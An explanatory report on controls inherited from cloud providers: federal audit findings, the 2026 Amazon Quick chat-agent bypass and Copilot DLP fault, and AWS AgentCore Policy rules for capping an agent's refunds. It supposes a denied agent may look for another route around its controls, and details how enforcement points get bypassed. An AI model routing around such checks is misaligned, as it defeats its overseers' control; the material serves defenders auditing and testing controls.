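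The reform should make the provider's evidence more current and easier to compare, but it does much less about the customer's duties. An agency that never opened the monthly reports can also ignore a stream of measurements, although it could set up software to check the stream and alert someone.

### Eight systems at four agencies

The most recent audit is *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Between April 2025 and June 2026, GAO staff examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies: the Departments of State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs (VA), and the Small Business Administration (SBA). At each agency, one system was finished software and the other was a platform for building applications. The auditors sent all four agencies the same questions, compared their documents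 with 12 criteria, and interviewed officials.

The criteria covered continuous monitoring, incident response, and service level agreements. Continuous monitoring included reviewing the provider's reports and collecting audit logs. Incident response included procedures for coordinating with the provider. A service level agreement sets out the performance the provider owes the agency and how to measure and enforce it.

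| Practice | Fully carried out | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | 3 systems | 5 | 0 |
| Incident response and recovery | 3 systems | 5 | 0 |
| Service level agreement | 5 systems | 1 | 2 |

Transportation met every criterion for both of its systems, and State did so for one. The other five systems had gaps. Still, the agencies fully met 69 of the 96 criteria that GAO rated (12 for each system), partly met 11 and did not meet 16. More than half of the shortfalls were at SBA.

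All 12 criteria cover the agency's share of the work, though some of it needs the provider's cooperation. GAO did not rate the providers' controls. For two systems, one at State and one at SBA, the agency couldn't show that it had reviewed the provider's monitoring reports. For three systems, including both of VA's, it couldn't show that it had collected and reviewed audit logs. VA's own rules require it to collect logs from all its cloud systems.

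The explanations were fairly mundane. State officials said the teams responsible had moved in a reorganization. SBA never signed the security plan for one system. VA officials said a vendor had tested the incident procedures for one system, but they gave GAO no evidence of the test. They also said the provider owned and operated both systems and that they could not supply its documentation. Federal rules still make VA responsible for the risk, so an official there needs some way to see that evidence.

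GAO rated agencies on what they could prove, which may be less than what they did. In a draft of the audit, GAO criticized Transportation for not documenting its use of tools that find vulnerabilities, but it withdrew the finding after Transportation produced the documents. Some of the other gaps could also be failures of record-keeping, although an official who has to accept a risk can't do much with an undocumented review.

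The sample is also small, with only four agencies. GAO chose them at random from two groups, those with at least 56 FedRAMP services (the median for large agencies) and those with fewer, after excluding the Department of Education and eight agencies it had audited before. GAO warns against generalizing from the result, but an earlier audit suggests that the problem extends beyond these four agencies. In 2023, GAO checked six practices at four other agencies and found that none had fully implemented all six.

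### Ten years of inspectors general's reports

CIGIE's *Best Practices for Federal Agencies to Strengthen Cloud Security* (2026) covers many more agencies. CIGIE is the council of federal inspectors general, the officials who audit agencies from within. Its working group found common problems in 35 earlier reports on cloud security that GAO and 19 inspectors general published between 2014 and 2024. The group sorted the findings into six themes and recommended 19 practices. Some reports appear under several themes.

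| Theme | Reports | Practices | An example from the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseeing providers | 12 | 3 | None of the Interior Department contracts that auditors reviewed set penalties for poor service (2024) |
| Protecting and monitoring data | 15 | 3 | The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had no inventory of its cloud data (2023) |
| Managing identity and access | 12 | 5 | At the Postal Service, 82% of accounts had been idle for 90 days but kept their privileges (2015) |
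| Managing configuration | 11 | 2 | Census Bureau assessments recorded secure settings that staff had not fully put in place (2019) |
| Continuous monitoring | 10 | 3 | The Labor Department did not always review its providers as often as its policy required (2022) |
| Assessment and approval | 13 | 3 | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had not implemented controls that were its duty as a customer (2019) |

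The SEC example is the clearest case of an agency neglecting its share of a hybrid control. CIGIE suggests that such neglect may occur because customers misunderstand shared responsibility and assume that the provider fully protects everything they run in its cloud. The Census Bureau, by contrast, did produce evidence, but it was wrong, so even an official who read it carefully would have been misled.

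These counts can't be used to estimate how often agencies fail, because the working group was looking for shared problems and had no reason to count systems without any. It did no new audit work and did not check whether agencies had since fixed the reported problems. The synthesis is more useful as a list of recurring problems at agencies as different as NASA and the Peace Corps.

### Why five defense officials did not read the evidence

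The 2023 Defense Department audit gives the clearest explanation of why evidence goes unread. DoD OIG examined five cloud systems, two from the Air Force and one each from the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. The systems ran on three commercial services, each with the required approvals at the right impact level.

The department approves cloud services in two steps. One of its agencies, the Defense Information Systems Agency, starts from the FedRAMP assessment, adds as many as 47 controls and decides whether the service may connect to the department's networks. An official in the relevant military service then approves the system that will use the cloud service. This official doesn't have to repeat the earlier assessments but must review their results and the provider's continuing reports.

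None of the five officials could show that they had reviewed all the required documents. The Army official didn't know about the requirement and thought the earlier approvals had dealt with the risks. The Navy official relied on those approvals and on scans of the Navy's own system, which would not reveal weaknesses in the provider's service. One Air Force official also relied on internal scans. The other reported reading the evidence before the initial approval but had no record of doing so, and did not review the provider's later reports. The Marine Corps official never asked for the documents.

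All five officials believed that the FedRAMP and department approvals were enough to mitigate the risk to their systems. The mistake is understandable, because the approvals were genuine and the officials had chosen services at the correct level. But the services had vulnerabilities that could let an attacker bypass login checks, gain extra privileges or change settings. According to DoD OIG, the officials would have learned of the vulnerabilities in each service from the documents. They could then have added their own controls or asked the provider for more.

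DoD OIG did not choose the five systems as a statistical sample, so the result doesn't show that most defense officials skip the documents. The auditors suspected a systemic problem because officials for all five systems had skipped them. They described an increased risk of attack but no actual attack. The Army agreed to review its approval again, while the Air Force agreed to update its guidance without saying whether it would revisit its two approvals. The federal oversight website still lists the Air Force recommendation as open.

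### A weak control, an undone duty or an unread report

An inherited control may fail to protect a system because the provider's control is weak, the customer hasn't done its share, or nobody has read evidence that would have revealed the problem. These failures need different remedies. For example, a new contract clause won't turn on two-factor login that a customer has left off, and an agency that reads its provider's reports carefully still can't update the provider's servers.

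DOT OIG found all of these failures at the Department of Transportation. Its auditors randomly selected 17 cloud systems at the department, which then had 29 it was required to report under federal security law. They examined security assessments, lists of known weaknesses and the providers' FedRAMP files. Random selection makes this sample better than those in the other audits, though it covers only one department.

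Some of the weaknesses were on the providers' side. One provider ran its web servers on an obsolete operating system with several known vulnerabilities, and its antivirus software did not scan files as programs opened them. These services had FedRAMP approval, so approval does not rule out serious weaknesses.

The department itself was responsible for other weaknesses. The Secretary's office did not require two-factor login for outside users of its document system. The agency that regulates trucking had not completed a security assessment of its main cloud environment since 2016, even though more than 25 subsystems ran on it. Its security officials cited the provider's FedRAMP compliance as one of the measures that made up for the environment's weaknesses, but they gave the auditors no evidence that they had reviewed the provider's monitoring.

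Security officials had not regularly reviewed the provider's monitoring for 13 of the 17 systems, and the auditors judged that all 13 were, or might be, at risk of compromise. Officials had read the monitoring reports for the other four systems, and the auditors raised little or no concern about three of them. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of reading the reports, because the auditors counted the lack of review as a weakness in itself. Offices that read the reports may also have been better run in general.

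The fourth system shows that reviewing a provider's reports isn't enough. The Federal Aviation Administration reviewed them for a cloud platform that hosts 13 other systems, but it did not review vulnerability scans of its own part of the platform, and some data crossed the platform unencrypted. The 13 systems could inherit these weaknesses, which their owners would not find in the commercial provider's FedRAMP file.

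In GAO's audit three years later, Transportation was the only agency with a perfect score. It may have improved, since it had accepted most of DOT OIG's recommendations. But GAO examined only two of its systems and did not name them, so those two may just have been well run.

### The case for reuse

These audit findings don't justify having every agency assess every cloud service itself. The median large agency in GAO's data uses 56 FedRAMP services and, without reusing existing assessments, would need a full assessment of each. Other agencies would repeat many of those assessments, and providers would have to admit one government assessor after another to answer mostly the same questions.

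Official figures for the savings are hard to find. GAO reports that GSA wants 20x to cut approval time by up to 50 percent, partly through more reuse of security files. This is a target that also depends on automation and better communication with providers, so it doesn't measure what reuse alone saves. One of the older reports in CIGIE's synthesis found that the Defense Department couldn't determine whether cloud services had saved it money, because it had no complete list of its cloud contracts.

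The Defense audit supports reuse in one respect. The shared process had documented the weaknesses, and the five officials needed only to read about them, which would have taken far less work than a new assessment. It makes sense to reuse the provider's assessment and spend some of the time saved on reading it and on the customer's own duties.

### Which findings apply to agents

The finding that agencies left security evidence unread applies most directly to AI agents, because it doesn't depend on the kind of software. An official who believes that an approval has settled the risk of a database can easily believe the same about an agent. The growing number of certified AI products may encourage this belief. Perplexity's certification lets agencies use its search service in an environment that FedRAMP has approved, but it can't cover an agent that an agency later builds on that service and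 connects to its own payment system.

Neglected customer duties are also a problem in agent deployments, and agents probably make them more harmful. A forgotten agent with a working credential and a daily schedule can keep issuing refunds, whereas an idle employee account does nothing until somebody logs in. Missing logs, like those VA may have failed to collect, would also be more serious, because the permit office needs logs to find refunds that bypassed the authorization service.

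Like the programs on the aviation agency's platform, agents also tend to run on several layers of other people's systems. The refund agent might depend on the IT office's authorization service, which runs on a commercial cloud. Somebody has to read the evidence for each layer, and the permit office can't assume that the IT office reads the cloud provider's reports. Monthly reports and annual assessments may be too infrequent for a system whose tools and model can change at any time.

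The failure rates in these audits, such as GAO's five systems out of eight, do not reliably predict how many agencies will neglect an agent. An obsolete operating system endangers an agent in much the same way as it does any other program.

The audits also did not test whether an inherited control would stop a forbidden request sent through an application, which is what matters most for an authorization service. GAO, DoD OIG and DOT OIG worked mainly from documents and interviews to assess whether agencies had managed their cloud services properly.

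## Amazon Quick and Microsoft 365 Copilot: platform settings that the AI feature did not obey

In early 2026, two large cloud products failed to enforce restrictions their customers had set. Administrators had switched off the AI chat agents in Amazon Quick, but employees could still use them. Other administrators had excluded confidential emails from Microsoft 365 Copilot, but it summarized some of them anyway. Both faults were in the controls the customers inherited from the providers, not in the customers' own settings.

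### The chat agent that stayed on

Amazon Quick is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for analyzing company data and asking an AI assistant about it. The insurer Allianz has rolled it out to 100,000 employees, according to The Standard's *Amazon bets on trust to get businesses using AI agents*. Every new Quick account comes with a default chat agent that can search the web, accept uploaded files, and use any dashboards, knowledge bases and actions the user has permission for.

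Some companies want that agent off, perhaps because their regulator restricts the use of AI. Security is another reason to switch it off. In its guidance on Quick, AWS advises customers to consider whether the assistant can read content from outside their trusted sources and whether it can take consequential actions, and switching it off should remove both risks.

The switch is part of a feature called custom permissions. An administrator creates a profile that blocks certain features, then applies it to one user, a role or the whole account. AWS said in its documentation that such a profile could completely disable chat agents, including the default one. On its business intelligence blog, AWS listed "Consistent Enforcement" among the benefits of custom permissions.

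Jason Kao, the founder of the security firm Fog Security, found that the restriction worked only in the user interface (Help Net Security, *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents*, 2026). The firm described its test in *QuickSight Authorization Bypass* (jcow, 2026), a report it filed with AWS under the username jcow. The firm blocked chat agents for an entire account, created a non-administrator user, and logged in as that user. The agent menu had disappeared, as expected. But when the firm sent a message about mangoes directly to the service behind the web page, the agent answered.

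An old login session could have explained this result, so the firm repeated the test with fresh credentials and again got an answer. Users could also get around the restriction without technical skill, because a chat window opened before the administrator applied it kept working.

Quick enforced the same restriction when the firm used the same login to search for agents, and refused the request. The search therefore had a working policy enforcement point that the chat lacked. Hiding the menu couldn't make up for this, because a web page runs in the user's own browser and the user can send requests that the page doesn't offer, which only the server can reliably refuse.

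### Why no second control helped

AWS customers can normally block an action in several ways. Identity and Access Management (IAM) policies allow or deny actions to particular users and programs. Service control policies limit what people and programs can do across an organization's accounts, and resource control policies limit what anyone can do with the organization's resources. A large company can use the last two as a backstop in case someone misconfigures a single product.

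None of these policies governs chat agents in Quick, so an explicit denial in IAM would have no effect on the chat. AWS's *Identity and access management in Quick* describes IAM as controlling some sections of the administration console, and an administrator who knew this could easily assume that it controlled the chat as well.

The only other way to block the agents was to give people the Reader role, which limits them to viewing dashboards. The other five roles had access to chat agents. For most companies, giving analysts the Reader role would defeat the purpose of buying Quick.

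Custom permissions were therefore a single point of failure, and strict account-wide policies gave a company no protection against this fault. Even with the fault gone, IAM policies still do not cover Quick's chat agents, so a security plan that cites them as the access enforcement for everything a company runs on AWS is wrong about those agents.

### The repair and the severity rating of "none"

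Fog Security reported the fault on March 4, 2026. AWS began deploying a fix on March 11 and finished on March 12, after which the service refused the same direct request. The fault let an employee use an agent that their own company had forbidden, but Kao found no way to reach another customer's account.

AWS rated the severity as "none", did not notify customers and published no security advisory. The report became public on May 12. The next day, AWS told Help Net Security that no customer data had been at risk and that customers did not need to do anything. It did not explain the rating or say when the fault began.

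The rating may result from how AWS scores vulnerabilities. According to its disclosure policy, AWS uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which measures harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and data. The default agent can reach only what the user already has permission to access, so an employee who used it against the rules would not necessarily have seen anything new. A very low score is therefore defensible under that system.

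Kao objected that administrators could not reliably enforce their restrictions and that AWS should have told them. He compared AWS's position to claiming that a door is locked when it is only closed.

After AWS repaired the service, customers had no software to update, but some may have had other work left to do. If a company had assured an auditor or regulator that its staff couldn't use the chat agents, that assurance was false, and the company couldn't correct it without knowing about the fault. It might also have wanted to find out whether anyone had used the agents.

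AWS's policy sets conditions for issuing a CVE, a public identifier for a vulnerability. Customers' need to assess the possible impact can satisfy one of these conditions, but the policy also requires a severity score of at least 4.0 out of 10. A fault rated "none" therefore can't qualify, even if customers need to know about it.

These rules work better for flaws in software that customers run themselves. In September, for example, AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) warned customers about a plugin that might let attackers obtain private source code, which gave anyone running an old version an obvious reason to update. The rules work badly when a control fails without exposing data, because the severity score doesn't reflect the customer's mistaken belief that the control works. Kao's argument for notification therefore seems right even if AWS scored the fault correctly.

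AWS has since fixed a different problem with the setting. Until August, new AI features in Quick were available to all users on release, and administrators had to block them afterwards. AWS's *Amazon Quick adds deny by default for custom permissions* (2026) announced that administrators could now block a whole category in advance, including features that don't exist yet. But the new option is part of custom permissions, so it still depends on the server checking the restriction for each new feature.

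### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions using the emails and files that a user can open. A company can keep some of this material from Copilot by attaching a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", and setting a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that excludes anything with that label. In June 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that these policies would also cover emails sent since the start of that year. Companies that already had a DLP policy for Copilot would get the extension automatically. The preview version had no alerts, audit records or simulation, so administrators could do little to check it except try it out.

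According to Microsoft documentation quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, a sensitivity label can exclude a document from Copilot in certain Office applications while leaving it available to Copilot Chat. Staff may not know this. In one of its Copilot policies, the NHS, Britain's public health service, tells staff that Copilot can't access information labelled "Official Sensitive". For Copilot Chat, that is true only if an administrator has also set the right DLP policy and Copilot applies it.

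On January 21, 2026, customers reported that Copilot was not applying it. Microsoft confirmed the fault on February 3 in service notice CW1226324. In the notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot Chat was incorrectly processing emails with a confidential label. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders did not appear to be affected. But sent replies often contain the message they answer, so TechRadar presumed that Copilot could also read some incoming mail.

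The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that Microsoft identified the cause and began deploying a patch within three hours of logging the problem. The rollout took longer, and as of February 20 the fix had reached most of the affected environments, according to TechInformed. Microsoft also says it deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers.

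The notices did not include the number of customers or emails affected, or the date the fault began. Microsoft dated the problem to January 21, but The Stack could not establish whether that was the date of a faulty update or of the first complaint. If an update caused the fault, a customer could have tested its policy in 2025, found that it worked, and lost the protection months later.

Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorized to see. This is plausible, since Copilot was reading the user's own drafts and sent messages. Microsoft also said that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". That is harder to accept, because although the policies were still configured, the DLP policy meant to keep these emails out of Copilot had failed to do so.

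Copilot can also cause harm by using an email that the user is allowed to open. For example, a manager who has a confidential draft about a planned price cut might ask Copilot to prepare an update for a client. Copilot might include the price cut, and the manager might not notice before sending the update.

Unlike AWS, Microsoft notified its customers, but the notice was easy to overlook. According to The Stack, the first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which readers could mistake for a complaint about the quality of the summaries. The alert went largely unnoticed until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it two weeks later. Even Tony Redmond, who runs Office365ITPros and whose own organization was affected, learned of the problem from a reader's comment. A useful notice would have named the control that failed, the period when it didn't work, and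 the emails customers should check.

### The setting, the assessment report and the direct test

The settings page in Quick accurately showed that an administrator had blocked chat agents for the whole account, and a Copilot administrator would have seen an active rule excluding confidential emails. But a settings page only displays what the administrator saved. Separate code has to look up the saved setting for each request and enforce it, and the page looks the same if that code is missing or broken.

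The platform's assessment report would probably not have helped either. Assessors for a SOC 2 or FedRAMP report might check how a provider reviews its code and manages access, often by sampling. To find the fault in Quick, they would have had to block chat agents and then send a chat request directly to the server. A large platform has too many combinations of settings and requests to test them all, so even an honest, competent assessment could miss this one. A provider can also break a control after the assessment ends. A researcher found the fault in Quick, and customers reported the one in Copilot.

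A direct test would have exposed either fault if the tester had chosen the right request. In Quick, a tester who used only the web page would have seen the agent menu disappear and concluded that the restriction worked. A direct request to search for agents would have supported that wrong conclusion even more strongly. Only the chat request revealed the fault. In Copilot, a test would probably have missed the fault if it used a labelled email in the inbox rather than one in Sent Items.

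A tester can choose the request more easily by starting from the action that the company wants to prevent. For Quick, that action is getting an answer from a chat agent. For Copilot, Redmond ran a simple test by sending a message labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. Microsoft had already repaired the fault in Redmond's environment, so this result shows only that the repair worked. The same test in late January would probably have revealed the fault, because sent messages go into Sent Items.

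Customers should repeat these tests on a schedule, because they often don't know when a provider has changed its code. A company could keep a labelled message containing a made-up phrase in Sent Items, ask Copilot about the phrase every week, and raise an alarm if Copilot repeats the message's contents. It would also need an unlabelled message with a different phrase. If Copilot can't find that one, its search may not be working, so a failure to find the labelled message wouldn't show that Copilot obeyed the label. Microsoft has since announced that users will see a notice when a DLP policy keeps content from Copilot, which should make the results easier to interpret.

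Providers generally have good reason to allow such tests. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* invites customers to test their own AWS infrastructure without prior approval, though a customer should confirm that this covers a finished product like Quick. In its disclosure policy, AWS also promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its rules, which include using only accounts they own or have permission to use.

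### When only the provider can repair the control

A customer that found either fault could report it but not fix it. In *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*, Banerjee (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum how vulnerable the Copilot fault left customers. Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator, replied that nothing can protect customers' data from changes to the provider's code, and suggested that worried customers consider managing their own encryption keys. Michev is right that using someone else's software always requires some trust. But customer-managed keys probably wouldn't have prevented the Copilot fault, because the service still has to decrypt messages for users entitled to read them.

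A cruder restriction may work better while the customer waits for a repair, as long as it doesn't depend on the broken control. A company using Quick could have moved its most sensitive teams to the Reader role for a week. A company using Copilot could have withdrawn it from people who handle confidential negotiations. Both measures disrupt work, so the company has to decide in advance which uses justify them.

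Customers can also limit the data the AI feature can reach. *Securing Amazon Quick from POC to production*, a guide to the product, points out that removing columns from a dataset is structurally stronger than hiding them behind permissions. If salary figures aren't in the dataset, a missing permission check can't expose them through that dataset. Removing data is harder with email because people need their sent messages to do their jobs. Microsoft recommends a separate feature that hides sensitive SharePoint sites from Copilot, but it doesn't cover mailboxes.

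Another option is to have the databases and document stores check access themselves. AWS recommends this for agents that customers build on its AgentCore platform, according to Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026). The agent passes on the employee's identity, and the database returns only records that the employee may see, even if the agent has been manipulated. But this would not have fixed either fault, because the employees were entitled to the data and their companies wanted to keep it away from the AI.

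The customer also needs information that only the provider has. Help Net Security advised administrators who had set custom permissions before mid-March to ask AWS how the fault affected their audit requirements. They could ask when the fault began and whether any logs show blocked users chatting with an agent. Customers with enough bargaining power could also ask for a contract that requires the provider to notify them whenever a security setting fails, whatever the failure's severity score. Other customers depend more on their own tests and on reading the provider's service notices.

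Independent testing matters even more when one company supplies both the agent and its controls, a point Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout made about Amazon and other major cloud providers in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). A customer that has reported a fault should rerun the test that exposed it before lifting any temporary restrictions, even if the provider has announced a fix. In February, Microsoft's repair reached some Copilot customers well before others, and the settings page would have looked the same to all of them.

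## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy: a shared policy service and how to check that it is used

Amazon Quick's customers depended on a restriction inside a finished product. Companies that build their own agents can instead use a shared authorization service, such as Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents and connecting them to tools. Policy checks tool calls against rules that the customer writes. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security and compliance teams can set these rules without modifying any agent's code. This lets a central team control agents that many other teams have built.

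AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains why AWS puts the check outside the agent. Prompt injection can override a model's instructions, so AWS treats the model as untrusted. Checks written into each tool are harder to evade, but they are difficult to audit when a company has dozens of tools.

### Attaching a policy engine to a gateway

If the permit office moved its refund agent to AgentCore, the agent would reach its tools through a gateway, a server that receives tool calls in MCP format and forwards them. The gateway is the policy enforcement point. The decision point is a policy engine, which stores the rules. An administrator connects the two with a command that names the gateway, the engine and a mode. In `ENFORCE` mode, the gateway holds each tool call until the engine has evaluated it, then forwards or refuses the call.

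This connection is optional, and leaving it out is much more dangerous than leaving out the rules. An attached engine with no rules denies every call, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*. But if a gateway has no engine, an agent that can log in to it can use all its tools, as Trend Micro's *Configure Policy Engine for AgentCore Gateway* warns. So deleting all the rules would stop the refund agent, while detaching the engine would let it refund any amount.

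An engine can also exist without a gateway. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* states that deleting a gateway doesn't delete its engine. An auditor who finds rules in an engine still has to check that a gateway uses them.

The same engine can serve several gateways, but a rule about a particular tool must also name a particular gateway. If the permit office adds a second gateway, its existing refund rule won't apply there. The second gateway will refuse refunds until somebody writes a rule for it, which is the safer way to fail. A rule that forbids something on the first gateway won't apply to the second either, and that omission is easier to miss.

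### What the engine knows about a refund

The engine's query contains the caller, the tool, the gateway, and the arguments in the tool call. The information about the caller depends on how the agent logs in. If it uses a signed login token, rules can use details in the token, such as a username or role. If it uses an AWS IAM identity, rules can use only the identity's name, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*.

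The facts a policy checks aren't equally reliable. AWS notes that the model can't alter a customer's status in a signed token, but the model writes the tool call's arguments. One AWS example forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and takes that date from the tool call. If the model gives a recent date for an old order, the engine will apply the rule correctly but to a false date, so the rule won't block the refund. The tool has to look up the real date to catch the error.

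The refund amount is less of a problem, because the amount the engine checks is normally the amount the tool pays. Staff approval is harder to verify, because if the refund tool had an argument called "approved", the model could fill in "true". The permit office needs evidence of approval that the model can't write, such as a staff member's own login token.

The office also wants refunds to go only to the card used for the payment. A Cedar rule can read the card number in the call but can't look up the original payment. The simplest solution is to remove the card number from the tool's arguments and have the tool always refund the original card.

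### A rule for refunds of up to $200

Customers can write their rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorization. The permit office's rule might look like this:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PermitFees___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund_agent" &&
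  context.input.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 20000
};
```

The first three conditions limit the rule to callers with a login token, to the refund tool and to the office's gateway. The `when` clause requires the token to carry the role "refund_agent" and the amount to be between one cent and $200. The tool takes amounts in cents so that the rule can use whole numbers even for partial refunds.

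Cedar denies every request by default. It allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. The order of the rules makes no difference. With this rule alone, and then with an added rule that forbids all use of the refund tool, the engine would decide as follows:

| Role in the token | Amount | Rules that match | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund_agent | $150.00 | permit | allow |
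| refund_agent | $200.00 | permit | allow |
| refund_agent | $200.01 | none | deny |
| refund_agent | −$50.00 | none | deny |
| staff_app | $150.00 | none | deny |
| refund_agent, after the office adds the `forbid` rule | $150.00 | permit and forbid | deny |

The last row is useful in an emergency because an administrator who suspects fraud can add one `forbid` rule without finding and editing every `permit` rule.

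Even a short rule can be wrong. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is supposed to limit refunds to "$500 or less", but its code requires an amount below 500, so the engine would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The rule in AWS's tutorial allows any amount under $1,000, including negative ones. Whether that matters depends on how the refund tool handles them.

AWS can find some errors automatically by translating Cedar rules into mathematical formulas. This analysis detects rules that can never allow anything, rules that allow everything, and rules that conflict. It can also show whether a change makes the rules more permissive. In one of AWS's examples, somebody adds a condition to an exception, which looks stricter but allows more orders. However, the analysis can't detect that the office meant "$500 or less", because "less than $500" is a consistent rule.

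The permit office's rule also applies to each call separately, so it would allow five refunds of $150 in a row. AWS now supports rules that depend on earlier actions in a session. These are written in Dogwood, a separate open-source language that also accepts every valid Cedar rule. InfoQ (2026) reports that the automated analysis does not cover these conditions.

### Two ways to log without blocking

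AWS lets customers test rules on real traffic before enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings that both use the value `LOG_ONLY`. One applies to the connection between the gateway and the engine, and makes the gateway block nothing while the engine still evaluates every call. The other applies to a single rule, which then doesn't affect the decision, but the other rules still do.

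Forgetting to switch the second setting out of log-only mode after testing is most dangerous for `forbid` rules, because the refunds they should stop can go through and probably nobody will complain. If the office's only `permit` rule for refunds is in log-only mode, the engine denies every refund, and somebody will soon complain.

AWS's sample list of rules includes one with the enforcement mode `LOG_ONLY` and the status `ACTIVE`. The status apparently means only that the rule is ready for the engine to evaluate, so an auditor who looks for the word "active" could wrongly conclude that the engine enforces the rule.

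Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, demonstrated the gateway-wide setting during the service's preview. The rules limited refunds to less than $1,000. With the setting on, Kanno requested refunds of $500 and $2,000, and both succeeded. The gateway's ordinary log entries for the two refunds differed only in their amounts and identifiers. Only a separate trace, a record of the steps in handling a call, showed that the engine's decision on the $2,000 refund was "DENY".

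Log-only mode is still worth using because AWS counts the requests where a log-only rule would have changed the decision. The permit office could use it to find out how many legitimate refunds a new limit would block. But somebody has to be responsible for switching to enforcement afterwards.

### Open Policy Agent and the AuthZEN interface

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used open-source alternative, a decision point that an organization can run itself with rules written in a language called Rego. OPA returns a decision, and the program that requested it has to carry it out. A company using OPA must therefore build or buy the enforcement point, which AgentCore includes in its gateway, but it can use the same decision point for agents on any cloud. The company's own platform team would then replace AWS as the provider of the control.

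Switching between decision points can be difficult. Curity's *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)* notes that an enforcement point designed for OPA won't work with a decision point based on XACML, an older standard, because the two use different query formats.

AuthZEN is an attempt to solve this problem with a common format. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) specifies a query with a subject, an action, a resource and optional context. For a refund, the subject could be the agent, the action could be "issue refund" with the amount, the resource could be the original payment, and the context could be the time. The answer contains a decision, true or false, and can include reasons. The caller may also attach an identifier to its query, which the decision point must return with the answer, making it easier to match records later.

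The AuthZEN standard doesn't cover the rule language or how the decision point manages its data, and it leaves enforcement to the caller. Gazitt and colleagues state that the decision point must trust the enforcement point, which supplies the facts and carries out the decision. So a decision point can comply fully with AuthZEN even if the refund tool sends it the wrong amount or never queries it.

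The decision point returns a denial as a successful web response, with the code 200 and the decision "false". The code means only that the decision point processed the query. An enforcement point that checked the code and ignored the decision would release every refund that the service denied. Errors such as a failed login to the decision point have other codes and aren't decisions, so the enforcement point also needs to stop the refund when no decision arrives.

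### What AWS can vouch for and what the deployer must set

AWS can vouch for the parts it builds and runs. It can provide evidence that the engine evaluates rules correctly, that a gateway in `ENFORCE` mode obeys the decisions, and that the service produces decision records. An independent assessor could check these once for many customers. Each deployer still has to get five things right:

| The deployer's task | What could go wrong | How to check |
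|---|---|---|
| Attach the engine | The gateway has no engine | Retrieve the gateway's configuration, where a missing engine appears as `null` |
| Set the mode | The gateway or an important rule only logs | Read both settings, then send a forbidden request |
| Write the rules | The limit is wrong, or another `permit` rule is too broad | Send amounts just inside and just outside the limit |
| Supply identity data | The gateway accepts anonymous callers, or the agent uses a staff login | Call without a token, then with another program's token |
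| Make the gateway the only route to the tools | Another program can call the refund tool directly | List everyone with permission to call the tool, then try from outside the gateway |

Copying sample code can cause the identity problem. AWS's tutorial turns off caller authentication for simplicity, and its refund rule accepts any caller. AWS tells customers to require a login in production. If a customer deployed the tutorial setup unchanged, anyone who could reach the gateway could request refunds of up to $999.

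The last row is the hardest to get right. AWS says the model can't circumvent the gateway, but also specifies that enforcement applies to tool traffic routed through it. A script that contacts the payment system directly therefore avoids the gateway's rules. In AWS's tutorial, the refund tool is a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs on request. Customers can connect a function they already have, but other programs may already call that function directly, and the gateway's rules don't apply to those calls.

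The permit office therefore has to restrict the function so that only the gateway can call it, and the payment system so that it accepts refund requests only from the function. AWS also lets customers attach access policies to gateways and to the environments that run agents. Those policies can keep unauthorized callers away from the gateway, but they don't limit who can call the function behind it. Credential brokers, which keep passwords and keys away from the agent, can also block some routes around the gateway.

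### Comparing the tools' records with the decisions

The permit office can check whether the agent's actions pass through the service by comparing the tools' own records with the engine's decision records. Suppose the payment system and the other tools recorded 10,000 actions by the agent last month, and the office finds a matching decision for 9,940 of them. If both sets of records are complete, the other 60 actions, or 0.6%, bypassed the service.

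The gateway's log contains only the 9,940 checked actions, so coverage calculated from it appears to be 100%. The total number of actions has to come from the systems where they took effect.

A bypass rate of 0.6% may be worse than it sounds. An agent whose action is denied may look for another way to finish its task, so the unchecked actions could be mostly ones that the rules would have denied. If all 60 unchecked actions were refunds of more than $200, the limit would have done little to protect the office's money.

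The office should compare every record, which software can do with little effort, because a sample could easily miss the problem. An auditor who picked 100 of the 10,000 actions at random would have about a 55% chance of finding none of the 60.

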